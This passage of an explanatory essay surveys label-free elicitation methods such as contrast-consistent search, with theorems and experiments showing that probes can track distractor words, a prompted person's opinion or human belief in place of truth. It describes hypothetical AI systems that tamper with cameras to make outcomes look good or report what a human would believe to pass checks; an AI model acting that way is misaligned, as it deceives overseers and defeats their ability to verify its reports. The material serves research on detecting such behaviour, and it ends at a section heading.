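# Where the normative target hides in label-free alignment and elicitation methods

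## What it means for a method without labels to have a target

A label-free method trains or reads a language model without using human answers or preferences for its examples. Researchers use such methods to get true answers, moral judgments and helpful behaviour from models, and on some tests these methods do as well as training on human labels. The rules a method follows usually permit many different answers, but the method ends up with one of them. That answer is the method's target, and it may differ from the one its designers wanted.

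### Why researchers want to do without labels

A large language model starts out as a base model, a neural network trained only to predict text. It can continue a recipe or a legal brief, but it hasn't been trained as an assistant. Developers usually do that training with labels. People write good answers for the model to imitate, and other people compare pairs of its answers and mark the better one. Developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, a separate network that predicts which answer a person would prefer. Its scores then guide reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error procedure that makes high-scoring answers more likely. According to *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025), Meta trained its Llama 2 chat models with nearly 30,000 human demonstrations and 3 million human preference judgments.

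All of this inherits the limits of the people involved. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* that a model that imitates human text may repeat common misconceptions. Similarly, a model rewarded for answers that look true can go on giving false ones wherever the raters cannot tell. Burns and colleagues did not expect larger models to fix this, because the problem lies in what the training rewards. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) warn in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that the problem may get worse as models enter fields where human feedback is less reliable.

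People can be weak judges of ordinary material too. Wen and colleagues asked five annotators which of two blog posts a man had written. The annotators chose correctly about 60% of the time on the test pairs, while a model with access to correct labels reached 80%. When prompted with the annotators' labels, the model fell well short of that accuracy.

Moral questions raise a different problem, because annotators disagree and norms differ between societies and change over time. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) give this as a reason to look for methods that need no moral labels in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*. A rater who accepts a faulty proof has made a mistake, but two raters who disagree about politeness may each be reporting their own norms accurately, and more careful labelling would not remove the disagreement.

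The alternative is elicitation, which means getting a model to show knowledge or skill it already has rather than teaching it something new. Base models are trained on enough text to learn concepts such as mathematical correctness or helpfulness, so perhaps a researcher only has to find the concept and get the model to use it.

### Looking inside the model

Some label-free methods work with the model's predictions and others with its internals. As a network processes text it computes long vectors of numbers, layer after layer, which researchers call activations. The activations for one sentence amount to a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A probe is a small classifier that takes this point and returns a property of the sentence, such as whether it is true. Most probes are linear. If φ(x) is the activation vector for a text x, the probe computes

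p(x) = σ(θ · φ(x) + b),

where θ is a direction in the space, b is an offset, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Training the probe means choosing θ and b. The language model itself stays as it was.

A steering vector uses the same geometry to change the model's behaviour. The researcher adds a fixed vector v to the activations while the model is generating text, so that φ(x) becomes φ(x) + v. A suitable v might make the model more agreeable or more likely to refuse.

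Burns and colleagues trained a probe for truth without labels by using contrast pairs, in which the same question is written once with each answer, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The most obvious difference between the two activations is that one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". They removed most of this difference by subtracting the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" activation, and doing the same for "No". Then they searched for a direction that gives the two members of a pair confident probabilities that add up to one, because a claim and its negation cannot both be true. This kind of rule about how labels must relate to each other is called a consistency constraint, and the method uses it in place of labels.

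### Factual and normative targets

A method's target is the labelling or behaviour it actually converges on. If a researcher tries to build a truth probe but gets one that detects cheerful wording, the target is cheerful wording.

Some targets are factual. A method that correctly labels claims such as "San Francisco and Los Angeles get less rain than Boston" has truth as its target, at least for rainfall. A normative target determines what counts as good, acceptable or helpful, or what should be believed.

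Factual and normative claims can look exactly alike in a prompt. Wen and colleagues used the ending "I think this Claim is [True/False]" both for the rainfall claim and for the claim that one response is "more helpful and harmless" than another. Alizadeh and colleagues used the same ending for "It's polite to quit a job with no notice". Grammatically, all these claims can be true or false, and the prompt doesn't mark where the subject changes from how the world is to how people ought to behave.

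The reference answers do not mark it either. The claim about quitting comes from the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of about 1.7 million crowdsourced moral judgments. It was released as a record of what the participants thought, and explicitly not as a standard to follow. "Most participants find this rude" is a factual statement about the participants. Suppose a developer picks the method that best reproduces the collection and builds an assistant on it. When a user asks, the assistant says without qualification that quitting without notice is rude. The participants' opinion has become the standard, although nobody argued that it should be. Similarly, the reference labels for helpfulness in Wen and colleagues' experiments are majority votes among four people.

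A method meant to find factual truths can also end up with a normative target. Suppose it picks out "what most people say" instead. Truth and majority opinion agree on most everyday claims, but where a misconception is popular, the method labels it true. Anyone who relies on the output is then following a policy of believing the majority, which is a normative target mislabeled as truth.

### Counting the labellings that a rule allows

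Ten yes-or-no questions, each written as a contrast pair, make 20 statements. If each statement can have one of two labels, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 ways to label the set. Requiring the two statements in each pair to have opposite labels leaves one free choice per question, so 2¹⁰ = 1,024 labellings remain.

The rule eliminates more than 99.9% of the candidate labellings but doesn't settle any of the ten questions. For each question, half of the 1,024 surviving labellings give "yes" and half give "no". The survivors include the true labelling, its exact reverse, and the labelling that gives "yes" whenever the question has an even number of letters. Any yes-or-no property of the questions corresponds to a survivor, and *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) bases a theorem about the method of Burns and colleagues on this fact.

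Adding logical rules only partly solves the problem. If a "yes" to one question implies a "yes" to another (Rex is a dog, so Rex is a mammal), one of the four combinations of answers to those two questions is ruled out, and the 1,024 possibilities fall to 768. A researcher can keep adding such rules, but a consistent set of beliefs will satisfy all of them whether or not it is correct. Many consistent sets help a language model predict text from the internet. Farquhar and colleagues mention the beliefs of political groups, cultures, superstitions and famous people.

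The arithmetic is the same for normative claims. Wen and colleagues give an example with two comparisons of which option is more harmless: lying or honesty, and hacking unit tests (cheating the automatic checks on a program) or writing correct code. Each comparison is stated in both directions, which makes four statements and 16 possible labellings. The rule of opposites leaves four. One of these labels both lying and hacking as more harmless, and it is as consistent as the one that favours honesty and correct code. Their method scores the second higher because the pretrained model assigns it a higher probability. Most people will welcome that result, but it comes from the model's pretraining text rather than from logic.

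### Where the missing choice can enter

If the rule leaves 1,024 labellings and the method returns one, something else has made the choice. It can enter at any of these places:

- The data, and the average a method computes from them, determine which differences between examples there are to find.
- The consistency constraint determines which labellings are admissible in the first place.
- The wording of the task points towards one concept and away from others.
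- The pretrained model's prior makes some admissible labellings more probable than others before the method has seen any data.
- The architecture and settings, such as the layer a probe reads or its random starting point, make some solutions easier to reach.
- The sign choice fixes which of the two groups a method has found will carry the name "true" or "good".
- The benchmark that a researcher uses to select the method brings in the preferences of whoever wrote its reference answers.

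The sign choice and the benchmark are easy to overlook because they come in after the label-free training is over. A labelling and its exact reverse satisfy the negation rule equally well, so a trained probe separates two groups without indicating which is the true one. Burns and colleagues scored both possibilities against the benchmark labels and reported the better score. They called this a simplification and sketched how the logic of "and" could in principle identify the true group without labels. Canavan and colleagues also chose the direction with the best score, and they read their probes from the layer where the method of Burns and colleagues had performed best on a set of mathematics problems. When Wen and colleagues compared that method with their own, they reported its best result over all layers and both directions.

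This is a reasonable way to score an experiment, since the sign is only one bit of information. But in actual use, that bit determines whether the tool marks true statements or false ones as true, and nobody has the labels to set it for questions beyond human ability.

The wording and the prior also limit what a method can find at all. Wen and colleagues tested an invented preference in which the better poem is always the one that contains the word "sun". The task description asked only which poem was better, and the method did no better than random guessing. The preference was in neither the description nor the model's idea of a good poem, so there was nothing to elicit. *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a shorter account of the same work by Wen, Ankner and colleagues, says that the method still needs human input, such as a task description or a constitution (a written set of principles for the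 model). So a sentence that asks which answer is more helpful is a small piece of human supervision, though its author may well not think of it that way.

### The human simulator

Researchers were worried about one wrong target before most of these methods existed. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, imagine a building called the SmartVault that protects a diamond. An AI system operates the vault's machinery. It predicts what the camera will show for each possible sequence of actions, then carries out a sequence whose predicted video looks good to a person. A video can look good because the diamond is safe or because somebody has tampered with the camera. The system has to take the tampering into account to predict the video correctly, so in that sense it "knows" about it. The proposal is to add a reporter, an extra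 part of the network that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room, and to train it on scenes simple enough for people to label with confidence.

Two very different reporters would do equally well in that training. A *direct translator* converts the system's own information about the room into human terms. A *human simulator* works out what a person watching the video would conclude and gives that as its answer. The two give the same answers wherever people judge correctly, so the training data can't be used to tell them apart. Their answers differ when the tampering is too clever for a person to notice, which is the case the diamond's owner cares about. If the people who label the scenes make mistakes, the human simulator fits the labels better than the direct translator does, because it reproduces those mistakes.

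Christiano and colleagues considered exposing the human simulator by comparing a reporter's answers across many different inputs. They worried that a bad reporter could then play a "look consistent game", giving whatever answers pass the checks that people are able to apply. They suspected that some cheating strategy always exists, since otherwise the checks alone would determine the truth. They thought the choice between consistent stories depends largely on inductive biases, such as a preference for simple models that have worked in the past. But they called this argument "very far from watertight" and left open that some check might make honest answers require the least computation. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe a different way to recognise a human simulator. It has to contain a description of how people think, so its activations should help another model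 predict what people will do.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues have since made the problem precise in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026). They call an answer truthful if it matches the world, and honest if it is the value the system considers most probable. Their example is a model that learns to judge computer code from an engineer's labels. Even if every label is right, "this code is correct" and "the engineer would call this code correct" fit the training data equally well, but they give different answers on code whose bugs are too subtle for the engineer. Their theorem generalises this to any training procedure that does not favour one system over another when both perform equally well in training, and any evaluator who would err somewhere outside the training data. Such a procedure may produce a simulator of the evaluator, even if the evaluator made no mistakes during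 training. If the evaluator did make mistakes, and they follow a learnable pattern, every fully capable system the procedure produces is such a simulator.

The theorem assumes a procedure with no preference for honest systems, so a procedure that favours them escapes it. One that looks at a model's internals as well as its behaviour might escape it too. This is part of the appeal of label-free probes, which also have no rater to imitate. But the base model learned from human writing, and predicting that writing well requires estimating what people believe. A feature that tracks "what a person would say here" satisfies the rule of opposites just as well as truth does.

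In the example with ten questions, suppose people are right about nine. The labelling that follows human belief and the labelling that follows the truth then differ on one question, and both are among the 1,024 survivors. A researcher who can only score questions to which people already know the answers cannot use accuracy to tell which of them the method has found, because the two labellings are identical on those questions.

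## Contrast-consistent search: a rule that many features satisfy

Burns and colleagues called their label-free truth probe contrast-consistent search (CCS). Its training rule has only two short terms, so a reader can work out by hand which probes score well on it, and a truth probe is only one of many that do. Researchers still build on the method. For example, *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) uses it to measure how robust a model's factual knowledge is.

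### The method step by step

The researcher starts with a set of yes-or-no questions and a prompt template, the fixed wording around each question. For film reviews, the template might end with "the sentiment of this example is", completed by "positive" in one version (x⁺) and "negative" in the other (x⁻). The researcher runs the language model on both versions and records the activations φ(x⁺) and φ(x⁻) at the last token (a word or piece of a word) in one chosen layer.

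Next comes the subtraction. If μ⁺ is the average activation of all the x⁺ texts and μ⁻ the average of all the x⁻ texts, the method works with

φ̃(x⁺) = φ(x⁺) − μ⁺ and φ̃(x⁻) = φ(x⁻) − μ⁻.

Without this step, a probe could just detect whether a text ends in "Yes", giving every "Yes" text a probability near one and every "No" text a probability near zero. These probabilities would satisfy the rule of opposites, but the probe would answer "yes" to every question.

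A linear probe then turns each centred vector into a probability, p⁺ for the "Yes" text and p⁻ for the "No" text. Training looks for the direction and offset that make the sum of two penalties as small as possible, averaged over all pairs:

L_consistency = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²

L_confidence = [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The consistency term penalises probabilities that don't add up to one. On its own it would accept a probe that outputs 0.5 for everything, so the confidence term pushes the smaller of the two probabilities towards zero. Burns and colleagues ran the training ten times from random starting points and kept the run with the lowest loss, which requires no labels. To answer a question, they averaged the two outputs:

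p̃ = ½[p⁺ + (1 − p⁻)].

A value above 0.5 means "yes", provided that the sign is right.

Suppose a good truth probe outputs 0.9 for "Are lions mammals? Yes" and 0.1 for "Are lions mammals? No". The consistency term is [0.9 − (1 − 0.1)]² = 0, the confidence term is 0.1² = 0.01, and the total loss is 0.01. Other outputs for the same pair would score as follows:

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency | Confidence | Total loss | Averaged prediction |
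|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 | 0.5 |

A different probe could favor "Yes" whenever a question has an even number of letters and "No" otherwise. "Are lions mammals?" has 15 letters, so this probe outputs 0.1 for the "Yes" text and 0.9 for the "No" text. Its answer is wrong, but its loss is 0.01, the same as the truth probe's. "Are cats mammals?" has 14 letters, and the two probes give identical outputs. Across the whole dataset, the letter-counting probe's loss need never be higher than the truth probe's, because the loss doesn't depend on whether an answer is correct.

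### The results of 2022

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models and ten datasets, which included film and product reviews, news topics, story endings and common-sense questions. They left one model, T0, out of the averages because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. Across the other five models, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy. Asking the models directly, with an adjustment that made each model choose both answers equally often, gave 67.2%. A probe trained with the correct labels reached 83.7%.

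The probe also seemed to contain information that the models' own answers lacked. When Burns and colleagues put a list of absurd answers before each question, one model, UnifiedQA, became less accurate in its own answers, falling from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy on that model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This evidence is limited, because the other models were mostly unaffected and a list of correct answers had a similar effect on UnifiedQA. The list may have disrupted UnifiedQA's answers in some other way than by leading it to give answers that it internally represented as false.

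When Burns and colleagues trained the probe on Amazon product reviews alone, it still averaged 71.8% accuracy across the datasets, so it had not simply picked up a quirk of one dataset. The models are now very old, and the percentages are mostly of historical interest. Later researchers disputed the explanation for these results, that truth has a logical structure few other features share.

### Two theorems about the loss

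Farquhar and colleagues proved that the loss cannot single out truth. Their first theorem generalises the letter-counting example. Let h be any function that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, and take the probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The two terms become

L_consistency = [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0,

L_confidence = [min(h, 1 − h)]² = 0.

The second line holds because either h or 1 − h is always zero. Every yes-or-no property h of the questions therefore has a probe that minimizes the loss and whose averaged prediction, ½[h + h], equals h.

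The second theorem covers imperfect probes too. For any probe p and any labelling g, there is a new probe that gives exactly the answers in g and has the same loss as p. The new probe keeps p's outputs wherever p's answer agrees with g. Wherever p's answer disagrees, it replaces p⁺ with 1 − p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁻.

The consistency term doesn't change because it is the square of p⁺ + p⁻ − 1, and the replacement only reverses the sign of that number. The confidence term needs a small correction to stay the same. Its original form rewards outputs near zero but not outputs near one, so a pair with outputs 0.9 and 0.2 has a confidence loss of 0.04, while the flipped pair, 0.1 and 0.8, has a loss of 0.01. Farquhar and colleagues changed it to the square of the smallest of p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. Flipping only reorders these four numbers, so both pairs now have a loss of 0.01.

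These statements establish that certain probes exist, but not that training will find them. A linear probe can only follow the letter count if some direction in the activations encodes it, and most arbitrary labellings probably have no such direction. Even among the features a linear probe can read, training might happen to favour truth. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge all this, saying that the outcome depends on the prompt, the optimisation algorithm and the model, and that no robust argument ensures that any of these will lead to knowledge. Experiments are therefore needed to determine what training finds in practice.

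### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues ran their experiments on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and on two versions of a smaller model, T5. They trained CCS from 50 random starting points each time. For comparison, they used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which points vary most, and k-means, which sorts points into clusters around centroids. They applied both to the difference between the two centred activations in each pair.

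In one experiment, they added the word "Banana" to the end of a random half of the film reviews and "Shed" to the other half, using the same word for both members of each contrast pair. All the methods had classified the reviews well with ordinary prompts, but the extra words reduced their accuracy on Chinchilla to 50%, which is chance. PCA and k-means sorted the reviews by the added word instead. The CCS results fell into two distinct groups, and many of the 50 probes identified the word with 100% accuracy. The methods do not always pick up the planted feature, since PCA and k-means still found the correct answers on a dataset about the topics of short texts. The version of T5 trained to follow instructions was also less affected.

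A probe that detects "Banana" gives both texts in a pair the same output, which the consistency term penalises, so it is not obvious why a word that appears in both should matter. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, offer an explanation based on combinations of features. Suppose one coordinate of the activations is +1 for "positive" with "Banana" and for "negative" with "Shed", and −1 for the other two combinations. It averages zero over both the "positive" texts and the "negative" texts, so subtracting the means does not change it. Within each pair, though, it takes opposite values, so a probe that reads it is confident and consistent, and calls every "Banana" review positive. This is one of the arbitrary probes of the first theorem, in a form that a linear probe can learn.

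Random words at the end of reviews are artificial, so Farquhar and colleagues next added a person's opinion to the prompt. They introduced Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, then gave her a randomly chosen opinion of the review, positive or negative. On Chinchilla, the label-free methods predicted Alice's opinion and did poorly at predicting the review's actual sentiment. On the instruction-trained T5, the effect was equally clear only when the prompt repeated the opinion several times.

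Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may have detected a repeated word rather than Alice's beliefs. The prompt contains "positive" or "negative" once in Alice's opinion and once in the proposed answer. A probe could satisfy the loss just by detecting whether the two words match, because they match in exactly one member of each pair. The experiment shows that the probes had the wrong target, but not whether that target was a belief or a repeated word.

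A third version removed the repeated word. Alice now classified short texts by topic correctly, except that she always gave a wrong answer when the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. The prompt showed a few examples and then asked about a new text. On company texts, almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer, although they did well on other topics. All the probes had the same training data and differed only in their random starting points. PCA and k-means mostly gave the correct topic.

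This would be the best evidence that a probe can follow an imagined person's view, but Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce it on three smaller models. On Mistral-7B, most CCS probes were highly accurate, and none consistently gave Alice's answers. The researchers suspect that a model of that size does not represent Alice's bias prominently enough. This is plausible, since Chinchilla is ten times larger, but it hasn't been shown.

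### Contrast pairs, variance and the missing logic

PCA has no consistency term, yet Farquhar and colleagues found that it agreed with CCS more often than two independent methods with the same accuracies would. They credit Scott Emmons with noticing that the original results from Burns and colleagues already suggested this: PCA on contrast pairs averaged 70.1%, against 71.2% for CCS. Emmons concluded that CCS's performance comes mostly from the contrast pairs and that its special loss adds little.

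A short calculation makes the agreement less mysterious. Choose any direction and let X and Y be the positions of a pair's two members along it. The subtraction step makes both average zero, so

Var(X − Y) = E[X²] + E[Y²] − 2E[XY].

The first two terms are large when the points lie far from the middle, which reflects confidence. The last is large when X and Y have opposite signs, which reflects consistency. As Laurito and colleagues explain, a direction with high variance in the differences therefore tends to score well on the CCS loss. So PCA also rewards consistency, though it was not designed to, and its agreement with CCS does not prove that consistency is irrelevant. But the agreement does mean that the loss mostly measures a feature's salience, or how much it varies within pairs, and does not favor truth over other equally salient features.

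Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, removed each of the two terms in turn, using Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and five datasets on which the full method works well. Accuracy stayed between 81% and 100% without the consistency term, which expresses the logic of negation, but fell to between 60% and 70% without the confidence term.

They traced this to directions along which the activations barely vary. On such a direction, every text gets a probability close to 0.5, so the probabilities for the two members of a pair add up to about one even if the direction represents nothing. The confidence term steers the probe towards directions with high variance. That helps when truth varies a lot in the data, but it also favours a high-variance feature over a lower-variance one that satisfies the consistency term equally well. Schouten and Bloem propose measuring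 consistency relative to the variance along each direction, which removes the dependence on random starting points. Their version performs about as well as CCS.

The learned probes don't follow the rule very closely. Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, found that the loss on questions outside the training set was sometimes above 0.20, the loss for answering 0.4 to everything. The probes often rated "Yes" and "No" as both true or both false, and still got the question right because they gave the correct answer a higher probability. Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, improved accuracy with a modified loss that produced probabilities clustered around 0.5. Such outputs are hard to interpret as a model's degrees of belief.

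### Cluster normalization

If salient features mislead the probe, one remedy is to remove them first. Laurito and colleagues extended the subtraction step to do this, in a method called cluster normalization. They average the two activations in each pair, which keeps only what they share. A clustering algorithm then groups pairs with similar averages. In the experiment with random words, this would ideally put the "Banana" reviews in one group and the "Shed" reviews in another. Within each group, they subtract the "positive" and "negative" means separately, and they scale each group to the same variance.

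The toy coordinate from the last experiment shows why this works. Among "Banana" reviews, it is +1 for every "positive" text and −1 for every "negative" text. Subtracting the group's mean for "positive" texts and its mean for "negative" texts makes every value zero, so the probe can no longer use the coordinate.

Laurito and colleagues tested the method on Mistral-7B. The table gives accuracies in percent. The last three rows cover true and false claims under three different prompts.

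| Experiment | CCS | CCS with clusters | PCA | PCA with clusters | Probe with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 53 | 77 | 51 | 81 | 94 |
| Alice's stated opinion | 56 | 77 | 68 | 69 | 85 |
| Claims, plain prompt | 66 | 65 | 66 | 66 | 81 |
| Claims, "literal" prompt | 73 | 74 | 79 | 79 | 81 |
| Claims, "professor" prompt | 76 | 76 | 79 | 79 | 81 |

The gains in the first row are large, though the probe with labels still does much better. For Alice's opinion, CCS improves a lot and PCA hardly at all. For the claims, which had no planted feature to remove, no method improves.

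The repair treats anything that both members of a pair share, and that divides the data into clusters, as a distraction to discard. This assumes that the pair averages contain no knowledge. Laurito and colleagues state this assumption and say that it seems to hold in practice but may need further investigation.

It can fail if the clusters are related to the answers. Suppose one cluster consists of questions about mammals, and the correct answer to all of them is "yes". Then every "Yes" text in the cluster is true, so truth is part of the cluster's "Yes" average and the subtraction removes it. The ordinary method has the same weakness for the dataset as a whole, which is one reason it matters that Burns and colleagues balanced the correct answers in their data. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* examines that choice.

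The decision is more delicate for normative questions. Suppose a set of questions asks whether it's polite to keep one's shoes on indoors in various countries. If the pairs cluster by country, the method subtracts each country's average answer. This removes a distraction for someone who wants a single verdict about shoes, but someone who thinks politeness depends on local custom would say it has removed the answer. Mean subtraction is therefore a point where the normative target enters the method, and adding clusters gives the subtraction more influence.

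### The template, the layer and the sign

The last rows of the table concern the prompt template. Farquhar and colleagues had noticed that it affected results on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Their plain prompt asked whether an answer was true or false. A "literal" prompt added instructions to interpret the question literally, research it carefully and avoid common myths. A "professor" prompt attributed the same instructions to a Professor Smith. On Chinchilla, accuracy was poor with the plain prompt and better with the other two, especially for PCA and k-means.

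Laurito and colleagues thought too many TruthfulQA questions were ambiguous, and their results on that dataset varied too much to support a conclusion. On a different collection of claims, they found the same pattern as Farquhar and colleagues. PCA's score rose from 66% to 79% when the prompt warned against myths, while the probe trained with labels scored 81% under all three prompts. So a linear probe could use the information needed to classify the claims under every prompt, but the wording affected whether a label-free method would find it.

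Farquhar and colleagues call these differences in wording irrelevant, because a detector of knowledge should work without an instruction to avoid myths. One could also say that the added sentences specify which sense of "true" the researcher means. Either way, the researcher has to choose a template. Choosing the most accurate one requires the benchmark labels, and without labels there is no principled way to choose.

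The layer matters for a similar reason. Burns and colleagues normally used the last layer, but for T5 and UnifiedQA the middle of the network worked better. UnifiedQA has an encoder, which processes the question, and a decoder, which produces the answer. When they put the absurd answers in front of the questions, probes on the encoder kept their accuracy, but the accuracy of probes on the decoder fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, a drop similar to that of the model's own answers.

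Roger found something similar in GPT-J, which was trained only to predict the next token. Adding "That's right!" after the proposed answer sometimes made probes on the last layer much less accurate, while probes eight layers earlier did better. Roger's tentative explanation is that the last layer keeps only what the model needs to predict the next word. If so, a researcher who picks a late layer is more likely to get a probe for what the model is about to say, and one who picks a middle layer may get something closer to the content of the text. The token position can matter too, since Schouten and Bloem got 71% on one dataset by reading the activations at the answer and 85% by reading them at the full stop after it.

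The last choice is the probe's sign, which researchers usually pick using labels. Burns and colleagues reported accuracy for the better of the two signs, so a probe that is right 30% of the time counts as 70% accurate, and no probe can score below 50%. Roger measured how much this helps by testing untrained probes with random directions, which averaged 75% accuracy on some easy datasets.

That is a more informative baseline than a coin toss, and it makes the original results look less impressive, though still meaningful. Burns replied that raising accuracy from 75% to 95%, as CCS does in the most favourable cases, cuts the errors to a fifth. Burns also doubted that random probes would do so well on most models and datasets.

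A researcher can choose the sign without labels. Suppose the probe puts two statements in different groups, so that one should be true and the other false. Joining them with "and" must give a false statement, and joining them with "or" must give a true one. The researcher can then tell which group is which by checking where the probe puts the combined statements. Burns and colleagues only sketched this idea, and Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang later used it in *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model* to make the method fully unsupervised. However, the procedure only settles the sign. Alice's beliefs can also follow the logic of "and" and "or", and if the probe has found those, the procedure labels what Alice believes as "true".

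### Could a few extra bits pick out the truth?

Burns (2022) anticipated much of this criticism in a post on the method's place in alignment research. Burns accepts that other features may satisfy the rule but argues that there will be few of them. A model might represent both "this is true" and "a person would say this is true", because each helps it predict text. Representing whether Bill Gates in particular would agree would help little with prediction, unless the prompt mentioned him.

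If this is right, the counting problem becomes much smaller. With 600 training questions, the rule of opposites allows 2⁶⁰⁰ labellings, so it leaves 600 bits undecided. Burns expected only one to three bits to remain among the features a model actually represents, or two to eight candidates. Even ten bits, or 1,024 candidates, would be acceptable. A researcher could run the method repeatedly to list the candidates, then look for a further property that only the model's own beliefs have.

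Burns suggests one such property, and credits the idea to Beth Barnes. On questions that only a superhuman model can answer, the feature for human opinion should be near 50%, while the feature for the model's belief should be confident. This would work when people know that they don't know the answer, but not when they are confidently wrong. With the engineer who overlooks a subtle bug, for example, both features would be confident, so confidence would not show which was which.

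Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, are more pessimistic. They observe that "commonly believed" obeys much the same rules as "true", since a claim and its negation cannot both be commonly believed. The two properties differ when opinion is split or nobody has considered the question, because then neither the claim nor its negation is commonly believed, although one of them may well be true. Ordinary benchmarks contain few such questions, because whoever wrote down the answers had to know them.

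They also show that human labels don't automatically solve the problem. They trained probes with correct labels on simple factual statements, using a version of Llama with about 30 billion parameters. The probes reached about 82% accuracy on new scientific facts, but only 37% to 41% on negated facts such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", worse than guessing. Adding the unnegated facts and some labelled negations about companies to the training data raised this only to between 53% and 60%. The probes had presumably learned something that correlates with truth in plain sentences but not in negated ones.

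To see how many candidates there are in practice, Roger trained one CCS probe, then another whose direction had to be perpendicular to the first, and so on up to 20. Their average accuracy declined only slightly. For a probe trained on all the datasets together, removing the first direction from UnifiedQA's activations lowered accuracy from 92% to 91%. Combinations of the 20 directions often worked as well, so Roger concluded that picking out the right one would require at least 20 bits.

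Burns disputed the last step, arguing that if true and false statements form two well-separated clouds in a space with many dimensions, many planes can separate them, and all of these probes would give the same answers. The objection is fair, and the accuracies alone do not settle it. Two probes that are each right 90% of the time could make exactly the same mistakes, in which case there is only one candidate, or they could disagree on as many as 20% of the questions, in which case someone would have to choose between several.

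Burns took another of Roger's results as support for a single truth-like feature. Roger had found that removing one direction, the difference between the average true and average false activations, reduced accuracy to chance. But a commenter then found the same effect in artificial data built with two independent informative dimensions, so the drop in accuracy is compatible with more than one feature.

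Burns made an exception for people mentioned in the prompt, and Alice is one, so the experiments with her are less damaging to Burns's argument than they first seem. They do show how easily the exception applies. Reviews, news articles and transcripts are full of people stating their opinions, and each person may add a candidate. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list of candidates is short even without such prompts, because many groups' beliefs help a model predict text. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) found in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* that many newer probes also have trouble with characters, failing when a model plays someone with false beliefs.

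The random words raise a different difficulty, because a feature that tracks "Banana" doesn't represent anyone's belief. A search for features that satisfy the rule would return it along with truth and human opinion, and a person would have to recognise it as irrelevant. That is easy for someone who planted the word. Recognising an unknown feature of real data as irrelevant requires checking the probe's answers against another source, and none exists for questions beyond human ability.

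Burns wrote in the post that the original results do not show whether the method can distinguish a model's beliefs from what a person would say. He guessed that language models at the time had only one truth-like feature, which corresponded very roughly to what a human would say is true. If that guess was correct, the 71.2% from 2022 measured how well a probe could recover human opinion.

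## Tests in which another feature is easier to find than the truth

Farquhar and colleagues misled the probes with random words and invented opinions that developers may never meet in practice, but Canavan and colleagues expect real data to cause similar trouble. They point out that in the usual benchmarks, nothing stands out more than truth does, half of the claims are correct, and every claim has a definite answer. They built datasets without these conveniences, tried a range of methods on them, and found that none was reliable.

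### The methods and the score

The experiments used the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base models. Canavan and colleagues imagined a developer who has unlabelled examples of a hard task and labelled examples of a much easier one. The developer doesn't know which misleading features the hard examples contain or how many of the claims are correct.

Some of the methods only prompt the model and compare the probabilities it gives to "True" and "False" as the next word. The prompt contains either no examples or examples the model labelled itself. Other methods are label-free probes, including CCS and PCA. The remaining approach is easy-to-hard generalization, which trains on easy examples with reliable labels in the hope that the result also works on hard ones. Canavan and colleagues trained a probe on simple claims that one number is larger than another, then applied it to everything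 else.

Several of the results are AUROC scores. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. It doesn't depend on where the cutoff between "true" and "false" is set.

### A professor's answer

Canavan and colleagues took school-level maths word problems from the GSM8K dataset and paired each with one correct and one incorrect solution, both written by language models. They asked whether the first solution shown was more correct than the second. Then they added a feature to the data. In one version, the prompt included a statement that a professor had given the answer from one of the two solutions, chosen at random. In another, one solution had extra exclamation marks and other punctuation. In a third, one solution was in the past or future tense.

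With the professor, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy on the 8-billion-parameter model. With the punctuation, most stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy, and with the tense, most stayed within 2.

Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion is the most salient of these features. That is plausible, but they did not measure salience separately from the damage it did, so the explanation comes close to restating the result. Unlike the other features, a professor's answer is normally evidence about a maths problem, and a model that sees one prompt at a time can't tell that this professor is right only half the time. Giving the opinion some weight is therefore not absurd, but it is wrong for a tool meant to work where experts make mistakes, because the tool would repeat their mistakes.

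### Political leaning instead of facts

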